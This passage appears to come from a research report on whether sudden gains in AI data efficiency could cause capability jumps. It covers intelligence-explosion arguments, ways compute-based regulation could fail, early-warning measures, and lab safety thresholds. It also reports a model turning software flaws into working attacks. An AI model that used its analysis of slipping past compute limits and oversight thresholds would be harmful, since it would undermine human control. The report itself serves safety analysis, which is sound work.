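Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could still be undiscovered, even though it would be profitable. He accepts that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that simple ideas can be overlooked for a long time, as wheels on suitcases were. He also compares the algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a solution can take a lot of work to find and still look simple and elegant afterwards. He expects language models to help find the algorithm only as ordinary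 research tools do. It would make little difference to him if they found it by themselves, because the danger he is worried about comes after the algorithm is found.

### Does saving data have to cost compute?

The large data savings described earlier came from bigger models, ensembles and many passes over the same text, all of which take more computation. If every method of saving data needed extra computation, a better learner would use up the spare chips instead of getting more from them. Byrnes estimates that the brain needs little data and little computation, which would mean that saving data doesn't have to take more computation. However, no published method comes close to learning language with so little of both, and his estimate of how much the brain computes is disputed.

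The compute needed for a given data saving can also fall. Mandal and colleagues matched an ensemble that had a tenfold data saving, using 4.6 times fewer passes. If the Slowrun's tenfold entry needed 4.6 times less compute, the setback would shrink to between 1.8 and 3.3 years. With enough improvements like this, an old method could start to produce large gains without saving any more data than before.

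A new method would probably start out slow as well. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Byrnes guesses that fitting the software to the hardware can make a hasty first version run perhaps 20 times more efficiently, and that a threefold improvement may still be available many months later. A 20-fold inefficiency cancels 1.9 years of growth in compute. Engineers would remove it in stages, which would spread the gain over months.

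### Do gains survive in large runs?

A saving measured in a small model may shrink in a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of filtering training text. One paper it cites found that filtering helps when compute is limited, but with enough compute it is best not to filter.

Many of the most important methods have instead helped more as models grew. Josephson's team tested several techniques on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Another, which reduces the memory a model needs, saved no compute at that size, though it later became important in large models. From these tests and a review of the literature, Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of past gains came from methods whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute.

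If a method's advantage grows with scale, discovering it later brings a larger immediate gain, which makes a jump more likely. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as the older networks. But an advantage that large is also hard to miss, so somebody would probably have found the method while its advantage was still small, which makes a jump less likely.

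Laboratories can also test an improvement at scales between a toy model and a frontier run. Josephson notes that an experiment on hundreds of H100s now counts as small at a leading company. Tests of that size can show whether the improvement's advantage grows with scale. A company that puts each improvement into its next model will also spread the gain over several releases.

DeepSeek-V3 shows why a large saving may not produce a jump. According to Josephson, its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, an eleventh as many as Llama 3.1, and used less powerful chips. The model reached the frontier but was not far ahead of its rivals, because the saving made up for DeepSeek's shortage of chips. A jump at the frontier would need a saving of that size at a company that has one of the largest computing budgets and had been using less efficient methods.

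### One discovery or many small steps?

Greenblatt's main objection to *Foom & Doom 1* is that people usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one. An early version of the new algorithm might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain. Someone would first train it on a huge cluster, perhaps combining it with a language model, and it would already be useful. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

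He also doubts that a simple algorithm has to be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to work out its contents. Chess and Go programs took years to get from the level of ordinary players to that of the best. Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from the level of a skilled player to far above any human.

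Evolution gives another reason to expect steps. It works by small changes that generally have to be useful on their own, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm should work to some extent. Byrnes can accept this, because he claims that partial versions would do worse than existing language models and so attract little attention. He also asks what would slow developers down once a version did attract attention. If they got stuck on a detail of how the brain works, they could look for the answer in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

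Greenblatt argues that the efficiency work itself would be the slow part. Closing a thousandfold efficiency gap with the brain takes research, and in the meantime developers are limited by how fast they can add chips. This seems more plausible than Byrnes's account, since researchers have studied the cortex for decades without agreeing on what its layers do. The change could still be fast, since Greenblatt expects the transition to take from about six months to a few years.

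### What the history of language models suggests

Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports his side. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, he contrasts two views of machine learning. On one view, people who try a new approach soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. On the other, many small improvements remain that would take thousands of person-years to find and that together make an enormous difference.

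As described earlier, Byrnes estimates that the core learning method has improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. That would mean developers got most of the benefit of transformers early. If a new kind of AI followed the same pattern, it wouldn't require a long series of small improvements. Byrnes expects it to develop even faster than language models did, because its experiments would be cheap and it wouldn't depend on better training text. He doesn't consider the comparison very strong evidence.

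One reader challenged the tenfold figure by listing about 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments behind it hadn't tested. Byrnes raised his estimate to tenfold, from between three- and fivefold, in response to comments. Another reader accepted that improvements run out quickly but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI systems that take over AI research will soon exhaust them too and progress will be slow until developers build more data centres.

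Both conclusions could be right, because they are about different things. The history suggests how much developers can improve a method after they find it, but not how much better the next method will be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolated from small experiments to put the transformer's advantage at about 91-fold at the scale of its first training runs in 2017. At today's rate, compute would take 2.8 years to grow that much. Yet language models became widely useful only over the following years, as developers collected more text and bought more chips. No method as important as the transformer has yet arrived when developers already had both, so we can't infer from the history how large the jump would be.

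### Would a lack of data stop an intelligence explosion?

A jump could also come from AI systems that do AI research. In an intelligence explosion, each improved AI makes the next improvement sooner. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers an explosion driven by software while the supply of chips grows only slowly. It concludes that a lack of data would slow the explosion but not stop it.

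In this account, high sample efficiency results from the explosion rather than causing it. The explosion starts when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought expects those systems to still need much more data than people do to learn a new skill, but to make up for it with speed, knowledge and numbers. If so, research could speed up sharply while AI was still bad at learning from little data.

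Forethought isn't very worried about the amount of data at this stage, because better algorithms get the same results from less data and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. Data quality is a bigger problem. Companies now improve their training data by filtering web pages and paying experts for worked examples. Once AI is better than the experts, nobody can supply better examples, and the systems have to use scarce computation to make their own. They can do this, for instance by thinking longer about each problem, but it is harder.

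The other problem is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about transformers from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs written by people. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A few papers written by the AI won't be enough for systems that need many varied examples to learn anything well. AI systems doing research could therefore match people at using old methods but be worse than people at using the ones the AI has just invented. They could generate millions of examples themselves, though that would take resources.

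Forethought argues that these delays don't prevent acceleration, because they affect every stage about equally. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 to 31.5 months, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

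The arithmetic holds only while the handicap stays constant. If it doubled with each step, the steps in this example would stop getting shorter. Forethought gives a reason to expect the paradigm tax to shrink instead, since it disappears once AI can learn a new method from a few papers, as people do. A large gain in sample efficiency would therefore remove one of the obstacles to using that gain. Data quality is more uncertain, because in most fields nobody has yet had to keep improving training data far above the human level. Forethought also accepts that the explosion might fail for lack of compute, because many improvements work well only in larger training runs.

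After the explosion, AI would still have to learn most ordinary jobs. Forethought expects it to be at least as sample-efficient as people by then, and argues that a learning method developed on computer tasks would work elsewhere. The AlphaZero algorithm, for example, can learn either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. If a thousand people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year. Dangerous skills might take longer, because records of them are scarcer.

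### When a gain would cause a jump, and what that means for compute limits

Compute-based regulation sets rules or limits for training runs based on how many operations they use. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would ban runs above 10^24 operations. How well such a limit would work depends on the same factors that determine whether a gain in data efficiency causes a sudden jump in capability.

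A large gain in data efficiency would cause a sudden jump only if the method used much less extra compute than it saved, at least while text is plentiful. A fixed compute limit would fail in the same case. If a thousandfold saving required no extra compute, a developer could use 10^24 operations to build a model that used to need 10^27, and that model would suddenly fall within the limit. If the method used as much extra compute as it saved, the dangerous model would need as large a training run as before, and the limit would still apply to it.

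The method also has to work in large runs. If it works only there, a limit on the size of runs would block both the large model and the efficiency gain. Forethought therefore thinks that strict limits may work better than people have assumed, with less need to ban research on algorithms. The proposed agreement assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the limit in 4.2 years. At the factor of 20 a year that MIRI expects for the near future, it would take 1.5 years. But if much past progress depended on ever-larger runs, both times could be too short once a limit was in force. This is also a reason not to keep expanding compute while slowing down work on algorithms, because larger runs make good new methods easier to notice.

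The gain would be sudden only if most of it arrived at once, in a form that developers could use quickly. Regulators can respond to a gradual gain by lowering the limit every year, but only the margin they set beforehand protects against a sudden one. A limit a hundred times below the dangerous level would still work after a tenfold gain without trade-offs, but not after a thousandfold one.

A jump in a particular field also requires a source of data about that field. A more data-efficient AI still can't learn hands-on laboratory technique without records, experiments or a good simulator. Where a lack of such sources limits AI, restricting compute does little to reduce the danger, and controlling access to the data and equipment matters more.

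Almost no compute limit would work in Byrnes's scenario. His estimate of 2×10^22 operations is a fiftieth of the proposed maximum, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups worldwide would be able to train such a system. He expects that knowing where all the large data centres are would help governments only slightly. If Greenblatt is right, the first useful versions would need a large data centre, and a limit would still work for perhaps a year. He puts the chance at about 3% that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

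## Have efficiency measures given earlier warning than benchmark scores?

Four past advances offer a rough test: the transformer in 2017, the Chinchilla correction in 2022, reasoning models in late 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Measures of data efficiency didn't clearly give the first warning of any of them, and for the Chinchilla correction they would have moved in the wrong direction. Benchmark scores didn't give much advance notice either.

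### What benchmark scores can and can't do

Benchmarks measure abilities directly, so an evaluator can detect an improvement without knowing whether it came from a better learning method, more chips, expert-written examples or software that lets a model keep notes. A data multiplier changes only when a method learns more or less from its data.

Testing a finished model can also come early enough to prevent harm. In its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes how the model found previously unknown security holes in real software with little human help and often turned them into working attacks. The company gave access to selected partners instead of releasing the model generally. The tests came too late to warn anyone that such a model was coming, but they affected who could use it.

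However, benchmarks become less useful as they saturate, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 hacking challenges from Cybench, and it solved each one in all ten attempts. Epoch AI found that several nearly saturated tests had obscured how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap.

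Test questions can also leak into training data, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. *Section 6*, a summary of the system card's chapter on capabilities, notes that Anthropic left out one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't rule this out. The gains on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, remained after Anthropic removed problems that the model might have memorised.

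A more basic problem with using benchmarks for early warning is that somebody has to train a model before anyone can test it. Evaluators can test small experimental models, but these often do no better than chance on hard tasks. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested three Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The smaller two solved 0.04% of the problems, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. Scores this low are almost useless for predicting when a larger model will start to succeed.

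### Two measures of the overall trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces the problem of saturation by putting 41 benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model four units above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one five units above scores 99.3%. The last two models differ by a full unit of capability, but their scores differ by only 1.1 percentage points. A harder benchmark would separate them more clearly, and the method uses the scores of models that have taken both tests to calculate how much harder it is.

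The paper fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

METR, a group that tests AI agents on long tasks, tracks a different kind of trend. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR has the model try each of over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity six times, then fits a curve relating success to task length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

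METR (2026) says that its time-horizon estimates have usually been accurate to within a factor of about two in either direction, with wider errors for the best recent models. Horizons for visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people have drawn large conclusions from just 14 samples. It notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon was 59 minutes, although the model succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks.

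Capability scores and time horizons mostly agree. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, differences in capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By that relationship, a capability gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to time horizons becoming 7.6 times longer each year.

In a note on how to tell whether AI is speeding up AI research, METR calls acceleration in these trends "intrinsically a lagging metric", because it appears only after a model has the new capabilities. Testing adds more delay, since METR needs at least one or two weeks per model and doesn't test every model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and METR added it to its chart on 8 May, with a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

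Detecting a faster trend takes longer still, because it requires several new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this on simulated scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If real accelerations happened in 20 of every 100 periods and the method caught them all, it would also give about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so three in five alarms would be false.

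METR has proposed a measure that might change earlier, called an agent's "expenditure horizon". This is the largest budget at which an AI agent improves something more than people would for the same money. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it estimates that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant ones. A sharp rise in this figure could be a sign that training efficiency is about to improve faster, though it wouldn't warn of a discovery made by people.

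### The transformer

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, also reported record translation scores. Outsiders therefore learned about the new method and its better scores at the same time. They could not tell from either that the design would later lead to chatbots that could write software.

In the experiments described earlier, the transformer's compute advantage over an LSTM grew from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. That growth would have been the important clue for a careful observer at the time. But these figures measure savings in compute, so we can't tell from them how much less text the transformer needed. The researchers also made the comparison years later, when they already knew which design had won.

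Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small experiments can be reliable enough to predict results for larger models if researchers tune the training settings much more thoroughly than usual. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, but it predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

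Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers also used their approach to work out where in a transformer to put the layers that keep the network's internal values in range, a question that had taken the field years to settle. A thorough comparison in 2017 might therefore have shown that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, but an ordinary one could easily have missed it.

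### The Chinchilla correction

Data efficiency would have been misleading in 2022 because, before the correction, developers trained models that were too large for the amount of text they used. By the formula given earlier, a model ten times larger than the compute-optimal size needs 3.5 times less data, but 2.9 times as much compute, to reach the same loss.

A developer who replaced such a model with one of the right size would use almost two thirds less compute but 3.5 times as much text. That change has a data multiplier of 1/3.5, or 0.29. Anyone tracking only data efficiency would have recorded a large decline just as developers learned how to get better models from the same chips.

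Predicting loss from small runs did reveal the gain, but the same approach had caused the mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used it to conclude that developers should increase model size much faster than data, and anyone who trusted that conclusion would have had the wrong advice for two years. Lourie and colleagues cite work that traced the disagreement between this advice and later findings to choices such as which parameters to count, how to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune settings separately at each scale. These choices matter most in small models.

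Hoffmann's team had trained hundreds of smaller models to work out the scaling law, so it had reason to expect the gain before it trained Chinchilla. Outsiders had no advance notice, because the team published the law together with Chinchilla's benchmark scores.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models improved through reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Neither requires a better way of learning from text, so a data multiplier measured in pretraining would probably have stayed flat. Reinforcement learning also yields very little information per token, so a measure of information gained per token might have fallen as developers used more of it. This can't be checked directly because there are no public measurements of data efficiency at the leading laboratories from just before the shift to reasoning models.

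Reasoning models scored higher on benchmarks as soon as they came out. On the original ECI scale, OpenAI's o1 scored 2.28 at its high setting, compared with 1.97 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap equals almost seven months of progress at the average rate. But earlier scores had not indicated that this increase was coming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that advanced the frontier during that year was a reasoning model.

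The paper also ran its acceleration detector on the real historical data. The best-fitting break came in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the twofold threshold for an alarm, so the detector would have missed one of the clearest accelerations on record. The break came several months before reasoning models appeared, so either its date is imprecise or something else had already changed.

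METR's trend took longer to become clear. In March 2025, METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported that possibility. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the group's 2026 update, puts the newer doubling time at about 3.5 months, which means horizons grow tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. After two years at that pace, horizons would be about ten times longer than under the old trend. *METR Time Horizons* also argues that companies made this progress without increasing compute any faster than before.

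In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and several that bend upward, to the early part of each of four series, then compared how well they predicted later scores, mainly over the next six months. Three of the four series had accelerated, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. The exception, a coding test called WeirdML, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which made any acceleration harder to detect.

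That firm result came about a year and a half after the first reasoning models. The three accelerating series also mostly measure mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas, so the result is weak evidence about skills such as laboratory work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview looked like a jump on some tests and ordinary progress on others. be7a, in *System Card*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, compares its scores with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

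| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| USAMO (US mathematics olympiad) | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| GraphWalks (following links through very long texts) | 80.0% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

The science test was nearly saturated, so it could show little improvement. Most of the large gain in mathematics was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Mythos Preview was well ahead of both earlier models in software and long texts.

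Anthropic built its own version of the ECI to measure the overall change, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one line to its frontier models before a chosen date and another to those after it. The later trend was 1.86 times as steep with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as steep with the break at Opus 4.6. The second figure depends almost entirely on the difference between two models released two months apart. The error bars were large because few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic also says a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the score.

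Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, about five months of progress at the old rate. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the line, so it did not continue the steeper trend.

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations for the jump:

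- It may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount.
- AI may have learned general skills that let it handle much longer tasks.
- AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times larger. If so, Anthropic brought forward progress that would have come later, and it can't keep increasing compute at that rate. However, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training took about 10^27 operations, which would be close to the industry's long-run trend, so the jump in compute may have been large only for Anthropic.

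The catch-up explanation also has some support. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reports an analysis by Ramez Naam that converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale. The analysis suggested that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead, without any acceleration across the industry. Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion was meaningful. A reader of Todd's post added that Naam's chart and Anthropic's use the same scores for Claude models, so they aren't independent measurements.

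Anthropic credits the advances to human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that AI had given them no significant help. Because Anthropic won't describe the work publicly, outsiders can't tell whether it produced a better way of learning from text or improved the training material or the practice tasks. A data multiplier might have been useful if the learning method improved, because small experiments at Anthropic would probably have shown the gain months before anyone could benchmark Mythos Preview. The multiplier might not have changed at all if the gain came from better material or tasks.

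Rare successes by an earlier model gave another kind of warning. When Anthropic first asked Opus 4.6 to turn security holes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test that left out some of the browser's defences, Mythos Preview did this very reliably. Anthropic had already published the earlier result. Though easy to dismiss, a success rate below 1% showed that the skill was within reach, and people could see this without knowing why the next model would be better.

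Benchmark scores could also predict other benchmark scores. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used earlier models' results to predict that it would have a time horizon of 16 hours. Todd estimated about 40 hours from Anthropic's index. METR's chart couldn't show which was closer, because both figures were at or beyond the limit of what its tasks could measure.

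### Training compute and predicted loss

Training compute may give the longest notice, because a large data centre takes about two years to build and outsiders can often see it under construction. But tracking compute doesn't capture improvements in method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year (uncertainty range 0.1 to 0.5) even if training compute stopped growing, which is more than half of the actual rate of 0.55. Tracking compute would also have missed most of what was new about reasoning models, if they didn't need training runs to grow any faster.

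Predicted loss reflects both compute and method, at least for pretraining. A developer uses small training runs to predict a much larger model's loss before paying to train it. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by other researchers that models trained on the same text have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, even if their designs and sizes differ. This finding supports using data efficiency as a warning, because if a new method reaches a frontier model's loss with a tenth of the same text, its model should have similar abilities.

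However, pretraining loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has yet reached. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed attempts to predict task scores from pretraining loss and found that the simple trends people hoped for fitted well in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Predicted loss also leaves out what a model learns in post-training, the source of much recent progress.

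### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when a model would acquire an ability that all existing models lacked. They started from the observation that a model which fails a task when prompted may succeed after fine-tuning on examples of it. With more examples, even weaker models succeed. Their method uses this pattern as follows:

1. Save copies of a model at different points in pretraining, and record the loss of each.
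2. Fine-tune the copies on different numbers of examples of one task, and test them.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores begin to rise above chance.
4. Fit a curve to those thresholds, and extend it down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

The curve is

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where D is the number of examples, E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, and k, a and C are fitted constants. A model with a loss below E should show some ability at the task.

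The researchers fitted the curve using copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest copies to see how early they could have predicted each ability. For MMLU, a broad exam, they could predict the ability with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model used. The figure was 3.9 for school maths problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

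If training compute grows fivefold a year, those figures correspond to 5 to 11 months of warning. OpenAI had predicted scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, which is equivalent to more than four years of warning at that growth rate, but only for abilities that the small models already showed.

On the APPS programming problems, the method predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The researchers had no model of that size to test this prediction. They also warn that the method may not work for models with a different design, or for agents that must combine many skills.

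This method in effect measures data efficiency for one skill, by tracking how many examples a model needs before it can do a task. If a new model needed only a tenth as many examples of a dangerous skill as its predecessor, an evaluator would have reason to expect the skill to appear soon without fine-tuning. This warning would be more specific than one from a data multiplier on web text, and it would also reflect gains from bigger models or better training material.

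Progress since then has been limited. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still gives fourfold as the result for this kind of forecast. Chance is one obstacle. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities appeared abruptly, at a point in training that depended on the model's random starting weights. Larger models acquired them earlier and more often. A forecast based on a few small models could therefore be wrong because of those models' starting weights.

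*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) looked for warning signs inside the networks themselves. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different random starts. All of them learned to continue a pattern that had occurred earlier in the text, but at different times. This ability depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. The time at which each model formed that component almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training.

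Howe then designed an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful by itself, and blocked the full ability in ten runs. The component formed anyway and caused a false alarm in every run. A stricter rule, which required more of the mechanism to be present, gave no false alarms. But the approach works only when researchers already know which components an ability depends on, and nobody has identified them for planning a cyberattack or designing a virus.

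### How the measures compare

The table scores each measure on the six tests set out at the start. "Unknown" means the studies discussed here don't provide enough evidence to judge.

| Test | Data multiplier | Benchmark trends | Training compute | Predicted loss | Fine-tuning forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Possibly months, but no confirmed case | None before a model exists | Up to about two years | Possibly months | About 5 to 11 months |
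| Missed jumps | Probably reasoning models; wrong direction for Chinchilla | Few, until tests saturate | Better methods | Gains from post-training | Skills nobody thought to test |
| False alarms | Unknown | 38% in simulations | Unknown | Unknown; poor tuning misleads | Unknown; only four tasks checked |
| Predicts dangerous abilities | Unknown | Directly, for the skills tested | Weakly | Simple trends in 39% of cases, on ordinary tasks | Promising, but not shown for dangerous skills |
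| Ease of measurement | Cheap, but new methods are secret | Needs only access to the model | Outsiders can estimate it | Small runs, but hundreds of them | Needs the model's weights |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak; depends on the reference | Weak if questions leak | Moderate; distillation hides compute | Unknown | Unknown |

The estimate of "possibly months" of warning from data multipliers assumes that a laboratory tests a method on small models well before using it in a large one. Laboratories normally do this, but nobody outside them has published a dated example. The false-alarm rate for benchmark trends comes from one detection method, which its designers describe as ad hoc, and a better method might do well with the same scores.

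Some measures can make up for weaknesses in others. Measuring compute doesn't capture better methods, but a data multiplier can capture some of them. Fine-tuning forecasts cover particular skills that the other early measures can't distinguish. However, none of the studies tested a combination of measures, which could also produce more false alarms than a single measure.

### Danger has grown without much gain in data efficiency

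The past few years give good reason to doubt that data efficiency is the right thing to watch. AISI's February 2026 estimate implies that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was growing almost sixfold a year. By the estimates given earlier, data efficiency improved by at most about 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year, while training datasets grew 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, only about a sixth to a third of the growth in useful data came from better efficiency, and the rest came from using more text. Compute and post-training also contributed to the growth in capability.

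A safety team that waited for a large gain in data efficiency would therefore have had no reason to expect Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Laboratories may have made large gains in secret, but unpublished gains can't be used to show that the measure works, and they would give the public no warning.

Learning from a prompt is a partial exception. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores described earlier shows that models need less experience to learn a new game, though better software explains part of the rise. But evaluators can measure this only on a finished model, so it gives no earlier warning than other benchmarks do.

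The best argument for tracking data efficiency is that it could reveal a kind of advance that hasn't happened yet. None of the four cases involved a sudden, large fall in the data needed to learn. If someone discovered a method that learned language from a thousandth of the text, small experiments should show it before anyone used it to train a large model, while a trend in benchmark scores couldn't. The four cases are weak evidence about how well the measure would detect such an advance, but much stronger evidence that a flat data-efficiency curve isn't reassuring, since dangerous abilities can grow quickly while data efficiency barely changes.

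## How can labs and evaluators track efficiency gains?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety thresholds that depend on how fast AI is progressing. None of them includes data efficiency, so a much better learning method would count toward them only after it had sped up AI progress in general.

### Thresholds for the pace of progress

Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to setting an efficiency threshold. That March, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. The lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", defined as two average years' growth in effective compute within one year. Anthropic estimated average growth from 2018 to 2024 at roughly 35-fold a year, so the higher threshold was about 1,000-fold growth in a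 year. In a year of otherwise average growth, a 35-fold data saving that needed no extra compute would have been enough to reach it.

The current policy compares rates of progress in capability. It has two conditions, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research, and not from more compute or other inputs. If Anthropic's researchers found a far more data-efficient method without much help from AI, progress could more than double without meeting the second condition.

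The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "critical" level for AI that improves itself. One way to reach it is for AI to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for models that have helped to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, but gives no number. In the framework's first version, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new safety tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute.

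A company can also act on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model. A lab could likewise treat a large efficiency gain in small experiments as a reason to act before the resulting model exists.

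### Outside reviews of Anthropic's evidence

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case also relied on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, and asked for more leading indicators.

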